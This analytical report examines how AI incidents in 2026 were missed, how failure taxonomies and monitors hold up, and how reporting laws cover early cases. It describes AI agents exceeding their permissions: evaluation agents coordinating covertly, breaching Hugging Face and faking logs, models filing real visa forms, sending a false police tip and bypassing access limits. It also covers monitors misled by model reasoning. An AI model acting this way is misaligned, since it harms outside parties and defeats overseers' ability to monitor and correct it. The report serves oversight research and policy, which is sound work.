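Even when it used the first label in July, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5's behaviour fell short of what it wanted and needed more training. But the new explanation led to further changes, including release tests for these behaviours and a hacking exercise with no permitted solution. Anthropic still believes that the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been properly isolated, so both sets of remedies are necessary.

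Anthropic does not consider this a new kind of misalignment. It had described milder forms of both behaviours in earlier models, and says the incidents changed its view of how serious the consequences can be. If the kind of failure was already known, Anthropic at first misclassified it despite having suitable categories. METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents independently.

### Wrong labels or unclear authority?

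OpenAI's planned reforms suggest that its delays may have had less to do with labels than with confusion about who could stop a test. The reforms include clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. OpenAI also acknowledges weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings.

This explanation fits the late-May observation well, since a team saw the behaviour but the leaders who handled the July outage did not understand its significance. It may also fit June 27. The responders had already described the agents' activity correctly, so a better label would have added little. They needed a rule that such activity required a halt, or someone with a clear duty to order one.

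Unclear authority is a much weaker explanation for what happened on July 5. Responders took the service offline and cancelled the agents' access within a day, so somebody clearly had the power to act. Evaluations probably resumed so soon because OpenAI thought it had dealt with a compromised service. Unclear authority is also a much weaker explanation for July 17, because nobody needed special authority to ask whether OpenAI's own agents had attacked Hugging Face.

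In the GPT-4o case, the testers' doubts reached people who could have delayed the release. But OpenAI's rules treated behaviour problems such as sycophancy as less serious than the safety risks that could block a launch. Labels and authority are hard to separate here, as they were with NASA's foam strikes, because a concern's label determined whether it could block a launch.

Commercial pressure is a third explanation. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the opening of a New York Times report that two employees told top executives OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that OpenAI could release the models on time. The newspaper saw the messages, and anonymous workers said that no extra security measures followed. If this account is right,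 the executives received a clear warning and had the authority to act on it, so neither a wrong label nor unclear authority explains their decision.

Anthropic stopped its hacking evaluations on the first day of its review, which shows how quickly a company can act on a suspicion. But this isn't fully comparable to OpenAI's choice on June 27, because Anthropic already knew that a similar problem had led to a break-in at another company. That gave it a better way to classify the problem and a stronger reason to act.

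The published record has too little detail to show how much each cause contributed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that OpenAI's report includes none of its employees' reasoning, so readers cannot tell why on-call staff let the evaluation continue. OpenAI also asked researchers from METR and Redwood Research to review the incident, but according to Nolan, it limited them to roughly the week of the breach, which excluded the decisions of May and June. On the available evidence, poor escalation better explains what happened with the first two warnings, and the security label better explains what happened between July 5 and July 17.

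### Would OpenAI's new monitoring have caught it?

OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The system uses AI to review a model's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. OpenAI already monitored many training runs and most of its internal coding agents this way, but not the evaluations in this incident.

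Monitoring would plausibly have raised some alarm, because the agents often wrote openly about what they were doing. One described its plan as "arguably unauthorized", which a fairly simple monitor could have flagged.

The claim about timing is harder to assess. OpenAI has extended its monitoring to evaluations like these, and for its investigation it improved the monitors' ability to find the types of behaviour seen in the incident. It acknowledges doing this with hindsight, but does not say how much of the improvement went into the system behind the claim. A monitor adjusted to find particular events will do well in tests on those events.

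A fairer test would be to run the monitor, as it was in early May 2026, on the evaluation records in date order. OpenAI could then publish the date of the first alert and the number of false alarms before it. OpenAI gives no false-alarm rate with its claim, and the rate matters at this scale. A monitor that wrongly flagged one run in 1,000 would produce 1,000 false alarms in a million runs.

Even if the claim is correct, the alarm would have come later than the warnings OpenAI already had. The on-call team investigated the agents' activity two weeks before the breach, and another team noticed it in May. The alarm would have helped only if someone had responded to it differently than to those warnings.

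OpenAI's new rule for responders may therefore matter more than the monitor. For the most severe alerts, staff should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. On June 27, by contrast, the evaluation continued because staff saw no need to stop it. But the rule still depends on how responders classify the alert, and they could dismiss a real warning as a false positive because the agents were taking part in a hacking test. OpenAI is also drawing up a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents. The list should help more with a repeat of this incident than with a failure that nobody has thought to include.

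Monitors that read a model's reasoning can also repeat the model's misclassification. Anthropic tested new monitors of this type on its incidents and found that they would have caught all except the Mythos 5 case, in which the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. Anthropic's live blocking monitors caught such behaviour reliably, although this was also a test on known events. According to Nolan, OpenAI's tests found that the written reasoning of Astra, a newer model, reveals substantially less about possible misbehaviour than that of its predecessor. A monitor that would have caught the agents of July 2026 may therefore do worse with their successors.

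## How complete are the current lists of AI failure types?

A taxonomy of AI incidents may leave out important failures, just as OpenAI's planned list of behaviours that staff must escalate may. If the taxonomy has many gaps, incidents that fit none of its categories will be too common to serve as a warning of new kinds of failure.

Researchers can sometimes estimate how likely the next incident is to be of a type that is not on the list, even though nobody can count the kinds of failure that have not happened yet.

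### The Good–Turing estimate

The standard method is the Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, introduce it with an example about wildlife. Someone who has recorded many animals wants to know how likely the next one is to belong to a species they have not seen. The estimate is:

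f1 / n

For AI incidents, n is the number of incidents on record and f1 is the number of types that have occurred exactly once. If a database has 200 incidents and 12 types have occurred once, the chance that the next incident is of a new type is about 6%.

Removing one incident from the database shows why this works. The remaining records will lack its type only if it was the only example. That is true of f1 of the n incidents, so an incident picked at random has an f1/n chance of having a type not found among the others. The next incident should have roughly the same chance of being of a new type.

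The estimate does not measure how many types are missing. A thousand unlisted types could together account for only 1% of future incidents if each is very rare.

### Trying it on 150 incidents

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Compound AI System Reliability*, sorted 150 incidents into 23 failure modes. All the incidents involved systems with several AI components, such as a search tool that finds documents and a language model that writes answers from them. Of the incidents, 97 came from open-source projects and 53 from companies. The most common mode, with 16 incidents, was a search index that no longer matched the documents or the model.

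The published table gives figures for only the three most common modes in each of five groups. It combines the rest into an "other" row for each group. Converting its percentages into incidents gives these counts:

| Group | Incidents | In the three most common modes | In the remaining modes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 38 | 33 | 5 |
| Generation | 31 | 26 | 5 |
| Tools | 29 | 24 | 5 |
| Orchestration | 28 | 23 | 5 |
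| Integration | 24 | 20 | 4 |
| Total | 150 | 126 | 24 |

Eight modes therefore share 24 incidents. The table does not show how many of the eight occurred only once, but the number must be between zero and four. Each group has at least one of the eight modes, which leaves three to place. The number is highest if all three belong to the integration group, which would then have four modes with one incident each. This puts the Good–Turing estimate between 0% and 2.7%.

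That would make the list look nearly complete, but the estimate fails here because Paul and Nandy first coded the incidents without a preset list, then merged similar codes into the 23 modes. If 30 of the original codes had appeared only once, the estimate would have been 20%. Merging each of those codes into a larger mode would then reduce both f1 and the estimate to zero, even though the incidents were the same.

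After merging, the new estimate covers only failures outside 23 broad modes, and a broad mode can include many failures that an engineer would consider new. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026), which applies the same statistics to gaps in training data, points out that merging categories gives only a lower bound on what is missing at the finer level.

Merging also violates the formula's assumption that researchers decide whether two incidents are of the same type without considering how many of each they have. If they avoid categories with a single member, f1 is zero however varied the incidents are. The next incident may still fit none of the categories, because researchers merged them without it. A usable estimate would require the original codes and the number of incidents under each.

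Even with those counts, 150 incidents is a small sample. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reviews an upper bound on the estimate's error. One term in the bound is √(ln(4/γ)/n), where n is the number of incidents and γ is the accepted chance that the error exceeds the bound. With 150 incidents and γ at 5%, that term alone is about 17 percentage points. The bound covers the worst case, so the actual error is probably smaller.

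### A finer list of failures

Li and colleagues used much narrower categories. They started with 5,001 sessions in which people worked with coding agents. A language model described what had gone wrong in the failed sessions, and software grouped the descriptions into 538 categories. At most 1,033 sessions had failed, so the average category had fewer than two failed sessions, whereas Paul and Nandy's modes average between six and seven incidents.

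Li and colleagues also developed a stricter version of the estimate for developers deciding when to stop testing. It gives an upper limit on the chance that the next session will contain an unseen type of failure, and developers can check it after every session without making it less reliable. In simulated testing, getting the limit below 10% took 3,045 sessions on average. Since only about a fifth of sessions failed, a 10% chance per session could still mean that about half of failures were of unseen types.

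Researchers have suggested several ways to decide whether a failure is new. The most useful for incident response is to ask whether the developer's existing fixes would deal with it. By that test, two types of failure are safe to merge only if the same fix works for both.

### What a new technology does to the estimate

Good–Turing also assumes that future incidents will arise in the same way as past ones. Li and colleagues note that the problem would be "hopeless" if the chance of a new failure could change arbitrarily from one test to the next, because earlier tests would then provide no information about later ones.

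Developers can correct for a difference between the mix of tasks in testing and in future use if they know what it is. They weight each failure by the share of that kind of task in future use divided by its share in testing. If spreadsheet tasks will make up twice as large a share of use as they did of testing, spreadsheet failures count double. But if testers never tried a kind of task, there are no results to weight.

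A new technology has the same effect on an incident database. Suppose a database has 1,000 incidents and an estimate of 1%. Companies then start to use AI agents, which cause 30% of later incidents, and half of those are of types not on the list. The true chance that the next incident is of a new type is now:

0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 50% = 15.7%

The estimate would be slow to reflect the change. Of the next 100 incidents, about 16 would be of new types. Even if all 16 were different from each other, f1 would be only about 26, giving an estimate of 26/1,100, or 2.4%. Database staff would notice the change much sooner by counting how many of the last 100 incidents fitted no category when they arrived.

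News coverage also distorts the estimate, because journalists are more likely to report the first time an agent deletes a database than the fiftieth. An estimate based on AIID would therefore apply to the next reported incident, which may not be typical of all incidents.

A list can include failures that have not yet caused incidents. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (Lambros and Wilson, 2026) compared the opinions of about 29 security practitioners with 6,639 labelled incident records. The practitioners ranked "persistent memory poisoning", an attack on what an AI system remembers, fourth out of 20 risks. It ranked 16th in the incident records, because hardly any public incidents involved it. A list based only on past incidents could easily have left it out. However, nobody can yet tell whether the practitioners were right to rank it so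 high.

### Twenty-three more cases and no new category

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* explicitly claims completeness. It sorts 695 incidents from 2016 to 2026 into 12 ways that interactions between people and AI agents fail, and an incident can belong to several of them. Some of these failures happen while the agent is working, such as "boundary violation", in which it does more than the user asked. Others concern what happens after an error, such as having no time to intervene. Still others develop over long use, such as emotional dependency.

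Two researchers described what had gone wrong in 200 of the incidents, then split, merged and redefined the modes in more than 16 rounds. In a later check, they found 23 missed incidents, all of which fitted existing modes. The paper concludes that the taxonomy was "saturated", meaning that further cases had stopped producing new categories.

Twenty-three cases are too few to support that conclusion. Even if one incident in eight needed a new mode, 23 in a row would fit the old ones about 5% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 100 needs a new mode, researchers would need about 300 incidents in a row that fit the old ones.

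The 23 cases also came from the same two databases and the same period as the rest, so they could not show how well the list would fit failures of newer technology. The researchers copied the databases on June 17, 2026, more than three weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The taxonomy excludes failures that occur entirely among agents unless they affect people. The breach did affect people, so a coder could probably classify it as a boundary violation, but that label would not record that the agents had cooperated.

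The paper acknowledges some of these limits. About 65% of its incidents involved systems with little autonomy, which it says may partly explain why the more autonomous agents needed no extra failure mode. It also says that agents acting for parties with conflicting interests are the most likely to need one. None of the 695 incidents had that structure.

### Why a label for everything is not enough

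Even when every incident fits a category, a coder may choose the wrong one or one too broad to be useful. "Boundary violation", for example, applies to 261 of the 695 incidents. These include an image tool that lightened an Asian student's skin when she asked for a more professional headshot, an agent that bought a dozen eggs when a journalist had only asked it to find cheap ones, and MJ Rathbun's attack on Scott Shambaugh.

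All three fit the definition, but they need different responses. The developer of the image tool should test it for racial bias. The shopping agent should ask for approval before it spends money. In Shambaugh's case, somebody had to find out who was running the agent. The category does not indicate any of these responses, so an incident can fit "boundary violation" and still be a new kind of failure.

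Lambros and Wilson, who help lead the OWASP list, provide direct evidence that a list can seem to cover every incident when it doesn't. Their baseline classifier assigned one of 20 risk types to every incident, but a human reviewer who checked 1,200 incidents found that about 38% belonged to none of the 20. Many of these were probably familiar problems outside the list's scope, such as biased hiring tools, so 38% is not an estimate of how many failures were new.

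The labels for incidents that did belong on the list also varied in accuracy. When three language models voted on the category, about 93% of the "prompt injection" labels were correct, compared with 13% of the labels for weaknesses in databases that store text as embeddings. The models often confused these weaknesses with data poisoning.

In a better test of completeness, coders who had not helped write the list would classify incidents that happened after it was finished. They could answer "none of these", and if they chose a category, they would say whether its usual remedy would have worked. Like the removed-category test, this would measure whether coders notice that a category is missing.

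### The taxonomy that grew by 67%

Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) tested an existing list against new material in *When AI Fails, What Works?* and found large gaps. But their taxonomy classifies responses to AI incidents, such as withdrawing a product or suing its developer, not the failures themselves.

They began with MIT's AI Risk Mitigation Taxonomy, whose compilers had collected 831 measures from 13 published frameworks and sorted them into 23 subcategories. Popchanovska and colleagues gathered 9,705 news articles from AIID, AIAAIC and the OECD's monitor. A language model found descriptions of responses in 6,893 of the articles. It then drafted categories from these responses, and the researchers compared the drafts with the existing taxonomy. They added nine subcategories, most of them in four new areas:

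- restricting or withdrawing a system
- legal and regulatory action
- financial and market measures
- avoidance and denial

The 67% figure, which is easy to misread, is the number of labels from the new subcategories divided by the number from the old ones. The language model assigned 9,629 new labels and 14,365 old ones, so new labels made up 40% of the 23,994 total. The number of subcategories rose by only 39%, from 23 to 32.

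This result shows why the source of the test cases matters. The old taxonomy came from policy documents, and its gaps appeared when researchers compared it with real events. By contrast, the 23 cases that seemed to confirm the taxonomy of agent failures came from the same databases as the incidents used to build it. The result is not evidence that lists of failures are equally incomplete. Part of the gap exists because frameworks that recommend good practice have no reason to include denying responsibility.

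The 40% figure also depends on the language model's accuracy. Popchanovska and colleagues checked 300 labelled texts and revised their instructions to the model until they were satisfied. Different instructions changed the share of labels in each category by only one to three percentage points. This suggests the labelling is consistent, but the model could still make the same mistakes under each set of instructions.

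### How well coders agree

A completeness claim also depends on whether different people would put the same incident in the same category. Researchers usually measure this with Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two reviewers each call 90% of incidents familiar and 10% new. Even if they assigned those labels at random in those proportions, they would agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). If they actually agree on 88%, kappa is only 0.33.

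Paul and Nandy report a high kappa of 0.84, but their two coders reached it after two rounds of reconciling their differences, so it probably overstates how well two newcomers would agree. If the coders were choosing among the 23 modes, chance agreement would be only about 6%, and a kappa of 0.84 would mean that they still disagreed on about 23 of the 150 incidents. That is nearly as many as the 24 incidents in the eight least common modes combined. Changing one label can create or remove a type that occurred once, so this much disagreement would make a Good–Turing estimate unreliable even if nobody had merged any codes.

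For the taxonomy of agent failures, two researchers independently coded 139 incidents and calculated their agreement before discussing their differences. Kappa ranged from 0.74 to 0.93 across the 12 failure modes. This is stronger evidence, although the same two researchers had written the definitions over many rounds.

MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) found much less agreement. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently classified ten AIID incidents using the tracker's instructions. MIT measured agreement on the two ordered scales with weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Kappa was 0.31 for severity of harm and 0.56 for risk level under the European Union's AI Act.

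| Source | What the coders classified | Incidents | Kappa | When measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paul and Nandy | Failure mode | 150 | 0.84 | After two rounds of reconciliation |
| *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* | 12 failure modes, each scored separately | 139 | 0.74–0.93 | Before discussion |
| MIT | Severity of harm | 10 | 0.31 (weighted) | Before discussion |
| MIT | EU risk level | 10 | 0.56 (weighted) | Before discussion |

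These figures are not directly comparable, because rating severity takes a different kind of judgment from naming a failure. But low agreement on severity matters for early warning, since many organisations first investigate the incidents that seem most serious.

The two reviewers then settled their differences, and MIT compared eight language models' labels with the agreed ones. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, the tracker's classifier matches the expert consensus about as well as two experts match each other. That is a low standard for severity. The comparison also somewhat favours the models, because labels that two people have discussed should contain fewer mistakes than either person's first attempt.

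Four of the eight models initially did worse than chance on the EU risk levels. After MIT rewrote the instructions, the best model matched or exceeded the human level of agreement on all five of the tracker's taxonomies. But MIT tested the new instructions on the same ten incidents it had used to improve them. With so few incidents, one changed label can move a score by ten percentage points. MIT plans a larger study, with some incidents set aside for checking.

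The pilot could not show how the models handle a new kind of failure, because MIT chose at least one incident from each of its seven risk domains and required the models to pick a single category from each taxonomy.

Two coders can agree on a label that leaves out part of what went wrong. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) reports perfect agreement between its two coders (a kappa of 1.00) on 20 incidents, although the second coder considered four of them ambiguous. One was a slowdown in Amazon's Alexa that took 11 days to reverse. Both coders attributed it to the software that delivers the model's answers, but the long delay also suggested poor monitoring, so someone searching the labels for monitoring failures would miss this case.

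### Broad lists last longer but give less warning

Sidhu and colleagues ask whether a taxonomy can cover every incident without overlapping categories and still be detailed enough to be informative. A list with the single category "something went wrong" would be complete, and coders would always agree on it, but it would not help anyone respond to an incident.

Detailed lists go out of date sooner. Sidhu and colleagues warn that a taxonomy written before the transformer would now put most incidents under "other". Their warning applies to lists based on how AI systems work. The 12 modes of agent failure avoid this problem because they describe what users could see, control or undo. They apply equally well to Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users taught to post racist messages in 2016, and to a coding agent that deleted a database in 2026.

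However, a list whose categories still fit after ten years of technical change gives little sign when something new arrives. In the older kind of taxonomy, a growing "other" category would at least show the maintainers that the technology had changed. A list with several levels, like CWE, could do the same if coders could choose a broad category and record that no specific type fits. A classifier that must always pick a specific type would hide the fact that the list has no matching one.

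## Do reporting rules let early cases in?

A growing "other" category can warn the people who maintain a list only if the odd cases reach them. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from an AI governance think tank, describes how the public learned of recent incidents with AI agents from independent researchers, AI companies, companies the agents had broken into, and government evaluators. It does not name mandatory reports as a source, although California and the EU already had reporting laws.

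### What developers must report

The EU's AI Act has two sets of reporting rules. Once the Act's high-risk requirements apply to a system, such as one that screens job applicants, Article 73 requires its provider to report any "serious incident" to a national authority. The incident must have led to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. A voluntary code of practice for those developers adds serious cybersecurity breaches to the incidents they should report and sets deadlines for reporting.

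California's SB 53 applies to companies that train the largest models. They must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

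An analysis by the California State Assembly describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Only the deception clause can apply before anyone suffers harm, and it excludes deception that occurs in tests designed to provoke it. Large developers must also send the state regular assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, according to the law firm O'Melveny. Those assessments describe what a company expects to go wrong, so they are a poor substitute for reports of actual incidents.

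New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and gives large developers 72 hours to report, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). An earlier version of the bill covered events that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", as San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* reported. A spokesman for the bill's author said these could include events that had not yet led to harm.

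| Rule | Who reports | Deadline | Near misses | Internal testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | No | No |
| EU general-purpose model rules | Developers of the most capable models | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | No general duty | Unclear |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | Only some deception | Partly |
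| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | 72 hours | No general duty | No general duty |

These thresholds mostly depend on how much harm has occurred. That makes sense for deciding which events deserve an official investigation, but the first example of a new kind of failure often causes little harm. Article 73 would exclude nearly all the near misses that AIID accepts.

### The Hugging Face breach fell below California's threshold

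At a state hearing on August 10, 2026, an official from the California governor's emergency services office said the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Nobody died, and the damage was far below $1 billion.

It is harder to say whether the deception clause applies. Mission Local reports that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. The test was designed to measure hacking, so the exception for tests that provoke deception may not apply. The state would still have had to conclude that the agents' behaviour showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and reasonable officials could disagree about that.

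A lower reporting threshold for the breach itself would have gained little time. OpenAI connected its agents to the intrusion on July 20 and disclosed its role the next day, two weeks before a 15-day deadline would have expired on August 4.

Earlier events could have given warning of the breach that began on July 11. If the law had covered the message board that an OpenAI team noticed in late May, a report would have been due about a month before the breach. For the June 27 alert, a 15-day deadline would have fallen on July 12, one day after the breach began, while New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on June 30.

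Those dates assume that OpenAI would have recognised the events as reportable. On June 27, responders considered the agents' activity part of a hacking evaluation, so they could have decided not to file a report. A reporting rule usually depends on how the company first classifies an event, so it can't catch a misclassified one unless it lists observable signs, such as agents exchanging messages outside their permitted channels.

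OpenAI notified EU authorities. But GovAI points out that the EU's rules do not require an outside investigation, or require developers to routinely share what they learn with each other. So even when a regulator is told about a case, other companies that could learn from it may never hear of it.

### Twenty visa applications and a false murder tip

On October 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed a different kind of event. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that an Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) cites a department official who said the model filed one visa application in May and 19 in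 August. The department processed none of them.

On July 18, another Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website while practising tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Police did not know about it until Anthropic told them on October 7, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam. The spam label kept the false lead away from detectives, but it also meant that nobody in the police department noticed an AI system had contacted them.

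Neither case would meet the harm thresholds in Article 73 or SB 53. The general-purpose model rules are unlikely to cover them either, since nobody suffered serious harm and the visa model used a public form without breaching the department's systems.

The single visa application in May was the early case. If Anthropic had noticed it then, it could have prevented the 19 in August. Anthropic found the incidents only in late September and contacted the department on October 8. A 15-day deadline that starts at discovery would barely have changed this timetable, because most of the delay came before anyone at Anthropic knew. Most of the delay with the fourth hacking incident in Anthropic's alignment assessment also came before discovery, since it went unnoticed from January to August. To find the visa applications sooner, Anthropic would have had to search its records for submitted forms while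 the tests were still running.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts these actions into four groups: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms, getting around a token or fee that restricted access to data, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on a web tool. Anthropic attributes most of them to "persistence", in which Claude works around an obstacle when it should stop. It considers them much less serious than its earlier hacking incidents. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut live web access for internal evaluations.

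Anthropic withheld the names of the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Readers learned of the State Department's involvement from an official who spoke to a journalist. A database built from news reports would have had a much vaguer record without that conversation.

### A federal definition that covers both cases

Within hours of Anthropic's disclosure, the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, said that companies must "immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and that this was "not optional". Curi and colleagues point out that the statement included no penalties. It also did not define an incident, and it mentioned a memorandum of understanding with the leading AI companies, so the statement's legal force is uncertain.

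A week later, three US agencies (NIST, NSA and CISA) published much more precise, but voluntary, guidance. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits or oversight its operator has set. It can happen during development, testing or use, and it counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. A "control near-miss" is an event that falls short of this but creates a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of it.

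Hoefer thinks the visa applications look a lot like a control incident. The remaining doubt is whether filing incomplete forms is "significant". The definition fits the Hugging Face case more clearly. It would have covered what the agents were doing on OpenAI's internal network by June 27, before the breach, and staff could not have dismissed that activity merely because it happened during a test.

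The guidance excludes actions that an attacker caused, for example through prompt injection. This separates two problems with different remedies, but a company may not know at first whether an attacker was involved, and waiting to find out would delay the report. The agencies do make one useful allowance for uncertain causes, which is that an agent that exploits a mistake in the setup can still cause a control incident. A company could not exclude an event simply by blaming a misconfigured test.

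Hoefer argues that a body of such reports could help the government distinguish a new class of failure from one that ordinary security practice can handle. Under the guidance, companies should make this possible by preserving evidence, agreeing on criteria and severity scores in advance, and setting up channels for outsiders to report incidents to them.

### Failures that developers cannot see

*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found that people, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents it examined. This is a good reason to accept user reports, since users may notice a wrong or strange answer that a monitor records as a normal response. The figure comes from faults in a service that people were actively using, so it is weak evidence of how many agent failures outsiders would catch.

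*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* proposes letting users, victims and anyone else who knows of an incident report it, and lists finding new risks as one purpose of such a system. SB 53 already directs California to let the public report critical safety incidents. But people can report an AI incident only if they know that an AI system was involved, and the Philadelphia police did not know. GovAI therefore recommends more reliable ways to trace an agent's actions back to whoever runs it.

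Incidents are even harder for developers to detect when a model's weights are openly available, because people can run the model on their own computers and the developer has no logs to search. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) proposes collecting reports from all the companies and people involved in deploying a system. It cites a June 2026 demonstration by University of Toronto researchers, in which publicly available models powered a computer worm that changed its strategy as it spread. If a criminal released such a worm, the victims and their security firms would probably see it long before the model's developer did.

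Matias and Zhang also criticise laws that use the cost of training a model to decide who must report. A small model with access to a company's bank account may be more dangerous than a large one that only answers questions. Matias and Zhang would consider how independently a system acts, what tools it has and where people use it. These criteria fit the agent failures of 2026 better, but they would also cover many small operators who have little idea what to report. Matias and Zhang therefore also want infrastructure that makes reporting cheaper.

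### Proposals for wider duties

*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) recommended mandatory reporting of threats to national security, but only after deployment. It would not have covered the Hugging Face breach or the visa applications, because both began in tests. CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* had already recommended combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reports, all sent to an independent body.

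GovAI's brief recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. These two changes would do the most to get early cases reported. Most of its other recommendations concern what happens next. Developers would have to preserve specified data, outsiders would investigate serious cases, and someone would check that the developer had made the promised fixes and shared the lessons.

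Independent investigation matters because a company can otherwise choose what outsiders examine. According to Mission Local, the METR and Redwood researchers who reviewed the Hugging Face breach agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. Mission Local reports that their review covered June 26 to July 13, a longer period than in Nolan's account, but one that still leaves out May. After Anthropic disclosed its first three hacking incidents, a letter published by Rep. Casar's office could only ask whether the company would release a report comparable in depth to OpenAI's.

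Developers including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also have an agreement to privately share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting* (2025). It was unclear in November 2025 how they used it. The agreement is limited to national security and public safety, so a case of a model filling in the wrong form would probably not have seemed relevant before October 2026.

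### Would wider duties bury the rare cases?

California's emergency services office defends SB 53's narrow reporting requirement. A spokesperson told Mission Local that the law was not meant to collect reports of every cyber incident at an AI company. If companies had to report every small deviation, officials could spend their time on routine cases and overlook the unusual one.

This is a serious objection. If just one in 10,000 of the 481 million transcripts that Anthropic searched contained a near miss, Anthropic alone would have to file about 48,000 reports with the government. The FDA's device database is a discouraging precedent because it holds millions of reports, many of which arrive months late.

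In February 2026, NASA's voluntary aviation reporting system issued about one alert for every 246 reports it received. This suggests that specialists can find hazards worth acting on among thousands of ordinary reports, so volume alone is probably not the problem. It is less clear that they find new kinds of hazard, because an alert might concern a familiar problem at another airport.

Several features of the aviation system make the volume of reports manageable. Pilots and controllers write only when they think an event is worth describing, and they share a technical vocabulary. The people who read the reports know the subject and do not work for the regulator. Airlines must separately notify the NTSB of accidents and certain serious incidents, so the voluntary system does not have to handle urgent reports. The aviation example supports a narrow duty to report serious events within short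 deadlines and a broad voluntary channel for puzzling ones, which is close to what CSET proposed.

It is hard to get AI companies to use the voluntary channel. Hoefer warns that a company that explains when it discovered a failure, and what its engineers knew, may be giving evidence to a plaintiff or prosecutor, whereas a pilot who reports a mistake is protected from punishment. After Anthropic came forward, the White House called the events "fraudulent" and said that it would not tolerate delayed notification. GovAI suggests testing a safe harbour, which would give some legal protection to developers that report early and candidly.

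Confidentiality would also be harder to provide. If NASA removes a pilot's name from a report about a confusing clearance, thousands of people could have written it. Only a few companies test advanced hacking agents, so readers could often guess which one a report described. Protecting individual employees might work better than keeping companies anonymous, because the engineer who sees an odd transcript may be more willing to report it than the company's lawyers are.

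Companies could give regulators far less to read by reporting kinds of behaviour, with a count and a few examples of each, as Anthropic did with its four groups. But the company would decide which events belonged together, and it could file a new kind of failure under "persistence" before anyone outside saw it. To guard against this, companies could attach full accounts of the cases that fitted their groups worst and of a random sample of the rest.
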